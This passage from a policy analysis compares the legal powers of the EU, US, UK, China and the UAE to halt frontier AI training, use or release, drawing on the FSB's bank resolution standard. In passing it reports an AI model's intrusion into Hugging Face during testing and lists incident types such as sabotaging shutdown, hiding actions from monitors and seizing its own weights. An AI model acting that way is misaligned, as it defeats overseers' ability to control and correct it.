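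The length of the halt probably matters more than the company's profits. A bail-in permanently wipes out owners, so officials have good reason to delay it. A 72-hour freeze would do little harm to a profitable developer, so officials should find it easier to order than a bank resolution, even against a national champion. A developer could lose its lead during a halt of several months, and the government would come under pressure to end the halt long before the evidence was complete.

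## What powers states now hold to stop AI development

No government has yet had to answer a questionnaire on AI halt powers, but most of the relevant laws are public, so anyone can attempt a first review by reading them. Five questions cover the main steps of a halt: whether an authority can stop a training run, stop a developer's internal use of a model, stop a release, order a compute provider to cut off supply, and do these things within days.

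This section calls a power explicit if a law names the action, even with conditions attached, and arguable if general wording could cover the action but this is unsettled. Like the FSB's funding review, the grid below counts only laws in force, with a cutoff at the start of December 2026. It excludes pending bills, though they show where legislators see gaps.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the most developed powers over frontier models. The European Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. It can request documents, under the European Commission's *Article 91*, and evaluate a model with access to its source code, under the European Commission's *Article 92*. Since 2 August 2026, the date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, it has also been able to request measures from the provider.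 The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
- restricting the model's supply on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The last of these is an explicit power over release. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

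The Commission's power over training runs is much less certain. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The power to restrict supply doesn't help, because the definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* covers only distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and an unfinished model is usually not on the market.

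The best argument for a wider power rests on developers' duties on systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which can happen before training ends. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treated a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run and expected providers to manage systemic risk from then on. On this reading, officials could evaluate an intermediate version, find a serious concern and request a pause to reduce the risk.

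A developer's lawyers would reply that guidelines cannot override an exclusion in the Act. They could add that a systemic risk must, by definition, have a significant impact on the EU market. That is hard to show for a model nobody can buy, although the definition also counts foreseeable harm. The Commission's position is stronger when a developer continues to train a model it already sells, because that training happens after the model's release. The exclusion applies most clearly to a new flagship model trained from scratch, which is also the case a halt would most need to cover.

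Internal use is uncertain for similar reasons. A developer puts an AI system into service even if it only uses the system itself within the EU, but a recital to the Act leaves out purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission might argue that an evaluation counts as such testing once the agents reach the open internet, as OpenAI's did in July.

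Article 93 applies only to model providers, so the Commission can't use it to order a data centre to cut off a customer. The Act sets no minimum waiting period, and the AI Office may skip the "structured dialogue" that can precede a request. Measures to reduce a systemic risk need an evaluation first, which could easily take weeks. The text sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, so the Commission could arguably do that within days, after hearing the provider.

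### Older American laws

The United States has no federal law written for halting AI development. Officials who wanted a halt would have to use laws that Congress passed for other purposes.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industry for national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Section 101 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can prohibit the use of particular facilities or divert them to another purpose. Read literally, these provisions could cover a data centre in the middle of a training run and the cloud company that operates it.

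The argument against using the Defense Production Act to halt AI development is that its allocation power exists to direct scarce supplies to those who need them for defence, and an order to leave 100,000 chips idle would not do that. Even a modest use of the Act on AI was controversial. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used a different section, on industrial information, to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Critics called that an overreach, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, which makes it a weaker standby authority.

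The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the US president block transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. The Act is well suited to stopping a foreign developer that rents American computers. A 2021 executive order relied on it to let the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' accounts with American cloud companies. It would be much harder to use against an American company's training run in the United States, unless lawyers could find a foreign interest in the run, such as an overseas investor. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which leaves government lawyers less room to read it broadly.

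Export controls are the only one of these tools known to have stopped a frontier model. But the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models formally applied only to foreign nationals, so a developer able to identify its users' nationality could have continued to serve Americans. Lawyers could also dispute whether giving someone access to a model on a server is an export. The government could use export controls against a training run by forbidding the developer's foreign staff to work on the model, but this might slow the run without stopping it.

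President Trump also signed an executive order in June that lets the government assess the national security risks of the most advanced systems before release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. These assessments could give officials evidence for a halt, but an executive order can't create a halt power that Congress has not granted.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

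Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran in July, wants the government to have "clear authority" to shut down rogue models. He evidently does not think the older laws provide it.

The bill would cover a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than 100 million dollars at US cloud prices. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, that buys 50 million chip-hours. On the chips of the earlier example, which each perform an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the threshold is:

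50,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is between the European and Californian thresholds, but it would change with the price of computing. If that price halved, the threshold would double to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. As training methods improved, more of the models the bill is meant to cover would fall below the threshold.

Under the bill, an emergency order requires a "covered incident". *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) broadly describes this as a risky action that the developer did not intend. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists several examples, including a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage also counts.

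Under the bill, the Homeland Security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and could then order a proportionate response, from disabling one capability to a complete shutdown. The developer would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and logs, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could check compliance through audits and inspections. They could also order the developer to reduce a system's computing power, but the bill as Anadolu describes it would not let them order the cloud company to do so if the developer refused.

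The fine for defying an emergency order is up to 20 million dollars a day. A developer with sales of 20 billion dollars a year takes in about 55 million a day, so it could afford to defy the order for a while. At the maximum rate, the fine would reach 600 million after 30 days, roughly the European maximum for a company of that size.

The bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside "structured testing" and involve a system the company offers to others. The intrusion began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Unless the law treats successive models as one system, a new model might not be covered until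 it had a full year of sales.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law fast enough. He also warned of "a false baseline of safety", in which companies do no more than the official minimum. That risk applies to almost any minimum standard. His concern about speed is more serious for this bill, because developers would have 15 days to report an incident, which is longer than the intrusion into Hugging Face lasted.

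At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers transparency, audits and incident reports, and would stop U.S. states from adding obligations in those areas. Broadband Breakfast's coverage of the act mentions no halt power. In November one of the act's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping state laws that protect the public better.

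### State laws in the United States

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official can order a developer to stop.

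The law gives California some information about internal use, which few governments have, but its reporting requirements are narrow. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it had nothing to report.

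New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a text closer to California's, without that ban.

A 2025 Texas law requires new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more, including data centres, to be able to reduce their consumption when the grid operator has to cut supplies. The operator can't use this power to halt a dangerous training run, but large new computing sites in the state must be ready to power down on an outside order.

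### The United Kingdom

British ministers have the broadest emergency power in force. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make regulations for an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Under section 22, these regulations can prohibit specified activities and allow the state to take or destroy property. Ministers could arguably use them to stop a training run, block access to a model or make a data centre cut off a customer.

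The Act lets the government respond quickly by making regulations before Parliament approves them. The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days of receiving them, and they last at most 30 days. The government can use this power only if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, and existing law is inadequate. It would be hard to argue that a 2 per cent chance of a model still in training causing a disaster next year meets these conditions. The government did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

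The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could add narrower powers, but it was still upcoming at the start of December, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A minister told MPs that the bill would bring data centres under cyber regulation (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the thresholds as 1 megawatt for most sites and 10 megawatts for a company's own site. At one kilowatt per chip, a developer could keep more than 9,000 chips in its own building without being covered. That is too few for a typical frontier training run, but enough to run many copies of a finished model.

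Part 4 of the Bill would let ministers give directions to regulated firms when national security is at risk. Ministers could argue that this covers ordering a data centre to stop hosting a dangerous training run, though the Bill is mainly meant to protect computer systems from attack. Parliament might not see every direction. The MP Ben Spencer complained that a minister had promised parliamentary scrutiny even of redacted directions, then sent a letter that said something slightly different (Hansard (2026)).

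Two UK legislators proposed clauses that would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves the power to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted one for the Commons, with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members (Sobel, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a similar one in the Lords (UK Parliament, *RUNNING LIST OF ALL AMENDMENTS IN GRAND COMMITTEE*, 2026).

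Several details of the Lords clause match the illustrative list of powers for an AI standard. Data centres and AI providers would have had to install the means to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. Ministers would have had seven days to report each order to Parliament. If officials closed premises or switched off systems to enforce the rules, the company could have asked the High Court to cancel the measure or award compensation.

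The trigger was weaker, because a minister could have acted only after an AI system in use or operation had contributed to a breach of other computer systems and created a catastrophic risk. The clause could have ended a training run, since shutting down a data centre would stop any training there, but it could not have stopped a run that had not yet caused such a breach.

The government rejected the amendment. *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar article by a software executive, says the government argued that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. This is a fair point about foreign models, and Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese ones. It is a weaker reason for having no power over training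 in British data centres or over copies of weights stored there. The TechRadar article also correctly says that Article 55 of the EU's Act contains no "red button" either, but the EU's power to withdraw a model is in Article 93.

The government added a clause of its own in October. Smith describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, wherever they are, and to make them test their models if British essential services depend on them. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information when someone loses "oversight or control" of an AI agent and an incident follows. Both are opinion pieces, and neither describes a power to order a halt. In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were also considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. TechRadar's *Lords call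 for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported that Sobel planned a bill that would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", but bills from backbench MPs rarely become law without government support.

### China and the United Arab Emirates

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, regulate services offered to the public. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can order it to suspend the service when it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. This is an explicit power over release, but it depends on a breach of the rules, and a provider might release a dangerous model without breaking any.

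Article 2 of the Measures excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Like the EU's rules, the Measures therefore leave out most training and internal use. To stop either, an authority would have to turn to general laws such as the Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024. In certain emergencies, that law lets officials restrict the use of equipment, suspend business activities that could make the harm worse, or control an area's electricity supply. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and public security emergencies, so officials would have to classify a dangerous training run as one of these.

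Chinese officials may need a statute to halt AI development less than officials elsewhere do. In November 2020, they summoned the managers of the financial technology company Ant Group, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's record share sale, two days before trading was due to start. This suggests the authorities could stop an AI developer quickly. However, a foreign government can't verify or rely on a power that depends mainly on the authorities' influence over a company.

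The United Arab Emirates is a useful test case because it hosts the large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. It has published AI strategies and principles, but it does not appear to have a federal law that provides for any of the five actions. It may have general emergency powers, but under the rule proposed earlier, these do not count until the state shows a sufficient legal basis. The government's influence comes from its ties to companies. The country's national security adviser chaired G42, the Emirati company building the campus, when the project began. The US government also has influence because the advanced chips need American export licences. Refusing licences would stop further deliveries but would not switch off chips already installed.

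### The grid

| | Stop training | Stop internal use | Stop release | Cut off compute | Act within days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Arguable: AI Act, Art. 93(1)(b), despite Art. 2(8) | Arguable: same provisions | Explicit: Art. 93(1)(c) | None: Art. 93 covers only model providers | Arguable: Art. 93(2) makes dialogue optional |
| United States, federal | Arguable: Defense Production Act, s. 101 | Arguable: same section | Arguable: Export Control Reform Act 2018 | Arguable: Defense Production Act, s. 101; emergency economic powers for foreign customers | Arguable: same laws; the June 2026 export order took effect almost at once |
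| California and New York | None: SB 53 and RAISE Act cover reporting | None: same laws | None: same laws | None: same laws | None: same laws |
| United Kingdom | Arguable: Civil Contingencies Act 2004, s. 22 | Arguable: s. 22 | Arguable: s. 22 | Arguable: s. 22 | Explicit: ss. 20 and 27, in an emergency |
| China | Arguable: Emergency Response Law | Arguable: same law | Explicit: Interim Measures, Art. 21 | Arguable: Emergency Response Law | Arguable: same law |
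| United Arab Emirates | None identified | None identified | None identified | None identified | None identified |

### Released models and models in training

Current law covers released models better than models in training, mostly because the powers over release are more explicit. The EU and China have an explicit power to stop a release, but none of the six rows shows an explicit power to stop training. If arguable powers are also counted, the same four rows show powers that might stop either a release or a training run.

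States' explicit powers over AI come from laws on products and public services. European and Chinese law both deliberately exclude development, because European product law traditionally applies when something enters the market and Chinese regulators are concerned with what the public sees. Emergency laws don't exempt development, since an order to close a building stops whatever happens inside it. But they usually require a close and visible danger, and the danger from a model in training is often neither close nor visible.

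An AI halt most needs clear legal powers over training, because training is the easiest stage to stop physically and nobody can recall published weights. States' clearest powers begin later, when a halt may already be too late.

In the earlier example of a halt across three states, the developer is American, the training run is in Abu Dhabi with six days left, and a copy of the weights is in Britain. The US government would have to rely on a disputed reading of the Defense Production Act. The Emirati government might act through the companies it influences, perhaps under American pressure. The British government could lock the copy only if ministers decided that an emergency was about to happen. If each step had an independent 50 per cent chance of working in time, the chance of all three working would be one in eight.

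The safeguards are also uneven. Britain's emergency regulations expire after 30 days unless the government makes new ones, and companies can challenge a European decision in court. The American government, by contrast, has not published its June order.

Short amendments could close some of the gaps. The EU could amend Article 2(8) to stop excluding models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold high enough to leave nearly all academic research exempt. Congress could remove the Kill Switch Act's exception for structured testing and extend the Act to unreleased systems. It would also have to remove the condition based on the previous year's revenue, because a model in training has no sales. Britain could let ministers act when a catastrophe is likely, before any computer system has been breached. The EU and the United States would still need a separate provision for orders to stop computing, addressed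 to data centres and cloud companies as well as developers.

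## Why states adopted the bank standard and whether they would adopt one for AI

Amendments like these would fill only a few pages, but governments have to want them. After 2011, many governments wanted bank resolution laws and passed them at the request of the Financial Stability Board, which had no authority to require them.

### How a text without legal force changed statutes

The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) states in Article 23 that it is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". A member that ignores the Key Attributes breaks no treaty, and no court can hear a complaint about it. Under Article 6, members commit to implementing international financial standards, undergoing peer reviews and taking part in monitoring. The Charter provides no penalty for breaking this commitment, but a government that does so may lose standing with other governments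 whose help it could need in the next crisis.

The commitment to the Key Attributes carried weight partly because the people who made it came from the ministries that would draft the new bank laws and the authorities that would use them. Central bank governors, heads of regulators and deputy finance ministers, or their immediate deputies, sit in the Plenary. Article 9 requires them to decide by consensus, so they had a chance to object to anything they could not accept and could hardly tell their parliaments that foreigners had imposed the standard.

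The FSB's predecessor lacked this advantage. The G7 countries set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, and it picked 12 existing financial standards to promote worldwide. According to Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016), the forum soon had a legitimacy problem because the countries that were supposed to change their practices had no seat on it. According to New Rules for Global Finance's *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* (2013), Canada's finance minister, Paul Martin, had warned in 1999 that nobody could reasonably expect sovereign governments to follow rules they had no part in making. In 2009 the G20 replaced the forum with the FSB, whose members include China, India and Brazil.

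When a body decides by consensus, one large member can delay the others. In 2025 the FSB paused further policy work on climate risks amid a retreat by the United States, according to a Reuters report carried by 106.5 The Buzz.

By 2011 many of these officials' governments had also recently lost money rescuing banks. Ireland, for example, put about 64 billion euros into its banks and had to borrow from other European states and the IMF. After such rescues, finance ministers could see the value of making creditors bear the losses from future bank failures. The G20 leaders' endorsement of the standard at Cannes also gave finance ministries a promise from their own heads of government to cite when they asked for parliamentary time.

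The IMF and the FSB kept some pressure on governments after the crisis faded. Since 2010 the IMF has required regular stability assessments of countries with systemically important financial sectors, and under Article 6 of its Charter, the FSB uses the published reports as evidence in its peer reviews. A government that neglects its bank laws can therefore expect criticism from both, even though neither has formally graded any country against the whole standard.

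The European Union went much further by turning the standard into binding law. Its Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 gave member states until the end of that year to enact resolution powers, with an extra year for bail-in. In October 2015 the European Commission took six governments, including the Dutch, to the EU's Court of Justice for missing the deadline. When the FSB published its review five months later, the Netherlands had all eight of the powers the review covered. The directive bound all 28 countries then in the EU, although only six of them had their own seats at the FSB.

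The directive probably achieved more than the reviews did. Of the seven jurisdictions with the full set of powers in 2016, only Switzerland was not bound by the directive. This comparison overstates the directive's effect a little, because Britain already had a resolution law from 2009. EU governments might also have refused to bind themselves if they had not first agreed on the substance in Basel. But most governments that relied on the non-binding standard alone still had gaps in their powers more than four years later.

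### A standard with a penalty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets the international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its recommendations are no more binding than the Key Attributes, but the FATF publishes lists of countries that fall short of them. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their failings under increased monitoring. The FATF asks other states to take countermeasures against the worst cases on the "black list", such as Iran and North Korea.

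An FATF listing is costly because banks abroad check payments from the listed country more closely or stop doing business there. The FATF itself imposes no fines. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold estimated that a listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The estimate depends on a guess about what would have happened without the listing, and countries may be listed when investors have other reasons to leave, but even a much smaller effect would concern a finance minister.

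The United Arab Emirates was on the FATF's grey list from March 2022 to February 2024 and tightened its enforcement to get off it. It has no seat at the FSB and was not an FATF member in its own right. A list with market consequences can therefore pressure states outside the organisation, which a review among members cannot do.

Grey-listing works less well against powerful countries, because banks can avoid a small financial centre at little cost but can't avoid using the dollar. No G7 country has ever been on the grey list, although FATF evaluators found in 2016 that the United States did far too little to identify the real owners of companies.

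### Which of these pressures exist for AI

AI has no established group of officials like the FSB's Plenary. National AI safety institutes have cooperated in a network since 2024, but they mostly test models and advise, and few could draft a statute or order a company to stop. Trade, interior and security ministries hold the powers that might be used for a halt, but they rarely meet their foreign counterparts to discuss AI.

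States have also not suffered a shared loss from AI. The July intrusion into Hugging Face alarmed many governments, but no finance minister had to pay for it. A disaster on the scale of 2008 would probably motivate states to adopt a standard, as Lehman's collapse did for banks, but by then the models that caused it might exist in many copies.

The IMF can examine countries regularly because its members accepted its surveillance in a treaty. The FSB could use those examinations without negotiating its own treaty. An AI standard would have no such institution to rely on, so its proponents would have to build one or persuade states to invite examiners.

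The EU could again make a standard binding on all its members, this time by amending the AI Act. But the EU has under 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, so such a law would cover few large training sites. It would mainly affect companies that want to sell to Europeans.

Market penalties are the easiest pressure to reproduce. A state on an AI grey list would find it harder to attract data centres if chip-making countries restricted exports to it, or if cloud companies had to do extra checks before building there. Both measures would depend on decisions by a few governments, above all the American one. An AI list would therefore be more exposed to politics than the FATF's, whose effects come from thousands of banks.

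Home states also wanted to avoid paying for the next bank rescue, and reform offered them a way to do so. A government that ends the expectation of bail-outs makes its own banks somewhat less competitive, because banks can borrow more cheaply when lenders expect a rescue. But the same government also gets the saving. The home state of an AI developer, by contrast, may see a halt as losing a race. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said of the contest with China that "if we get behind, nothing else matters", according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*.

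### How much 23 out of 24 can miss

Counting the states with bank resolution laws gives a rough but fair measure of progress, because each law protects the state that passed it. A similar count for AI halt laws could be badly misleading, because computing power is concentrated in so few states.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China around 15 per cent, but its data coverage was low. In October 2026, the Indian news outlet ABP Live gave the United States about 72 per cent and India 1.6 per cent. It also cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 78 per cent of the capacity added in the first half of 2026 was American. Bessent claimed an American share of only 50 per cent for 2025 and predicted 80 per cent by 2028. His 2025 figure is far below the three-quarters Epoch AI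 reported for May of that year, so he may have been counting other kinds of computing too.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's total AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. The earlier examples use an effective speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is realistic for one H100. The table applies these shares to that total to show how much computing could escape a halt if one jurisdiction had no halt law.

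| Jurisdiction without a halt law | Share of world AI compute | H100-equivalents | Clusters of 100,000 chips this could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 12.3 million | 123 |
| China | 15% | 2.6 million | 25 |
| India | 1.6% | 270,000 | 2 |
| A host outside the FSB with 1 per cent | 1% | 171,000 | 1 |

In each of the first three rows, 23 of the FSB's 24 member jurisdictions comply, which is 96 per cent. If the missing one is the United States, their laws cover at most 28 per cent of the computing power. In the last row every FSB member complies, and the uncovered chips could still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 days:

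10²⁶ ÷ (171,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.46 million seconds

The shares and the total come from different dates, and the chips are spread over many sites and busy with other work. But Stanford HAI also found that the total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 1 per cent of the total would exceed 560,000 H100-equivalents a year later.

Two likely refuges, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, are not on the FSB's list of members. The Abu Dhabi project is only part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, according to Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026). At one kilowatt per chip, the project's first 200 megawatts could power 200,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. In Malaysia, NDTV reports, the Chinese company ByteDance was using 36,000 advanced chips through a cloud partner, which let it legally use hardware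 that US rules keep out of China. At the same speed per chip, those chips would need about 80 days for the same run.

The picture is less bleak when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All five are American, so a US law addressed to owners would also apply to their data centres abroad. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the Abu Dhabi cluster, which gives the US government some control there too. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, China's share, measured in electric power, falls to about 11 per cent when counted by owner.

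Reviewers of an AI standard should therefore publish the share of compute that halt laws cover, by location and by ownership, alongside the number of states covered. They should also name every uncovered state with enough chips for a frontier run. In the example, a frontier run takes only 100,000 chips, or about 0.6 per cent of the world total.

### Acting alone

A bank resolution law reduces a government's own bail-out costs even if no other country passes one. But a government that halts AI work alone benefits less if the work moves abroad or a foreign rival does it instead.

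The earlier example involved a 2 per cent chance of 50 billion dollars of damage, an expected loss of 1 billion, and a 30-day halt that cost 144 million. Suppose the state ordering the halt would suffer a fifth of the damage. If the halt removes the danger, the state saves an expected 200 million dollars, more than the halt costs. If half of the danger reappears elsewhere, the state saves only 100 million, less than the halt costs, but the world as a whole still saves 500 million. Other states therefore have good reason to want the halt, and perhaps to help pay for it, even when the state that must order it would lose money by doing so.

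How much a state can achieve alone depends on its size. Most of the world's chips are in the United States, so American developers could not quickly replace their domestic computing abroad. A US halt would slow them considerably for some months, even without help from other states. But the Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead fragile and says that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers. A halt law in a small host state would achieve very little alone, and the state might lose its data centres to a neighbour without such a law.

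### When a race still leaves room for a halt

The race objection is decisive only if a government believes winning would leave it better off than a joint halt. The table shows state A's outcomes in invented units, where higher is better.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | −2 | −12 |
| A continues, expecting to win safely | 3 | −10 |
| A continues, fearing loss of control even if it wins | −5 | −10 |

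If A expects to win safely, it does better by continuing whatever B does, and no standard will persuade it to stop. If A fears that it could lose control of its own models, it prefers a joint halt to winning alone, but it still doesn't want to halt alone. Let p be the probability A gives to B halting as well. A should halt if:

−2p − 12(1 − p) > −5p − 10(1 − p), which means p > 0.4

A government with this fear would benefit from almost everything the bank standard provides, because statutes, drills and peer reviews would help it judge whether B could and would stop. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but even a frightened government won't halt if it is confident that its rival will carry on.

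Governments disagree about how real this danger is, and many have no settled view. Even intense rivals could share the fear, because losing control of a model would also harm the state that built it. Bank regulators in rival financial centres shared a similar interest, because they competed for business but would all suffer in a crash.

Standby powers make the choice easier because a government can enact them without giving up the race. The law requires some drafting, a small staff and a few drills. A rival might discount it, though, because ministers who later decide against a halt can leave it unused. An untested statute in B would raise A's estimate of p only slightly, much less than an order B had enforced against one of its own developers.

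Legislatures could also make their laws take effect only once named rivals had passed equivalent ones. This would protect them from acting alone, but a single holdout could block everyone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force. A safer design would bring the powers into force immediately and make the length of a halt depend on what others do. The authority could order a short halt on its own judgement, and continue it for months only if the main rivals had also stopped.

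Market access could persuade governments that don't fear losing control of AI. The EU could refuse to admit new models trained in states without a halt law, and the United States could attach the same condition to export licences for chips. An American government might demand a halt law from Gulf states that host its chips while rejecting one at home, since such a law would help it control how exported chips are used. This pressure could close small refuges, which is most of what the FATF has achieved with its lists, but it would do little to persuade the United States or China.

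### Proposed institutions

Several writers have proposed international bodies for AI, and their proposals have very different legal requirements. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, suggested a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the FSB. This technocratic body would work with national regulators and standard-setters to contain the disruption AI might cause. Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted technology companies to take part in AI governance, and proposed separate arms-control talks between the United States and China. They did not specify what powers each state should have in its own law.

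Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would certify states instead of companies, checking whether a state's rules and enforcement met international standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export specialised chips to them. The proposal cites the FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping as models. It best addresses the problem of small refuges, because uncertified states would lose customers and could lose access to hardware.

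The MIRI team's draft treaty of 2025 is much stricter. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the size used in the examples here, and restrict some research. States would have to gather their chips in monitored sites. The halt would apply continuously from the day the treaty took effect, whereas standby powers leave developers free to work until an authority finds a danger.

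*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of states that could write technical standards:

- The original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, such as the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Korea, would be quick and expert but would have low legitimacy.
- A group that added China would be slower and somewhat more legitimate.
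- A global group would have the most legitimacy, but little speed or expertise.

The paper suggests the first group for safety thresholds and the second for plans to respond to incidents. A halt standard contains both, but China holds too much compute to be left out. The paper also warns that the main existing forum, a joint committee of two international standards organisations, typically revises its standards only every five years. The British institute has since become the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both in 2025.

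The table compares what each approach would require. The judgements about law are inferences from the proposals.

| Approach | Binding international law | New national statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Geotechnology Stability Board | Not needed to start | Needed for any halt power it recommends |
| Standards written by AI safety institutes | Not needed | Needed only to make a standard compulsory |
| Certification of states | Probably needed for the organisation and to settle conflicts with trade rules | Needed for regulation and trade bans |
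| MIRI draft treaty | Needed | Needed |
| Standby halt powers on the FSB's model | Not needed for the powers and reviews | Needed |

In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must normally consent to a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can block it. The FSB's approach avoids that vote, although each legislature can still refuse to pass a statute. Even the automatic 72-hour freeze could be based on matching national laws, as British recognition of foreign bank measures is. Rival states would find it much harder to arrange inspections of each other without a treaty, because foreign inspectors would need guaranteed access and legal protection.

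A non-binding standard could be a first step toward a treaty. In banking, the EU adopted binding rules after its largest members had agreed on the content at the FSB. Supporters of an immediate ban would object that this took three years, and that AI developers would keep working during a similar delay. The objection is serious if the danger is close. But states with no domestic halt powers would also have to wait for their legislatures before they could carry out a treaty, so work on the statutes would not be wasted.

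### Positions at the end of 2026

In his letter of 28 August, Andrew Bailey came close to applying the FSB's old argument about banks to AI. The summary of *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) calls for safe release "on a global basis". *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026) quotes him as writing that differences in legal frameworks, among other things, "may themselves become a source of vulnerability". The FSB had sought more similar bank laws for much the same reason. But Bailey's request concerned the release and deployment of models, not their training.

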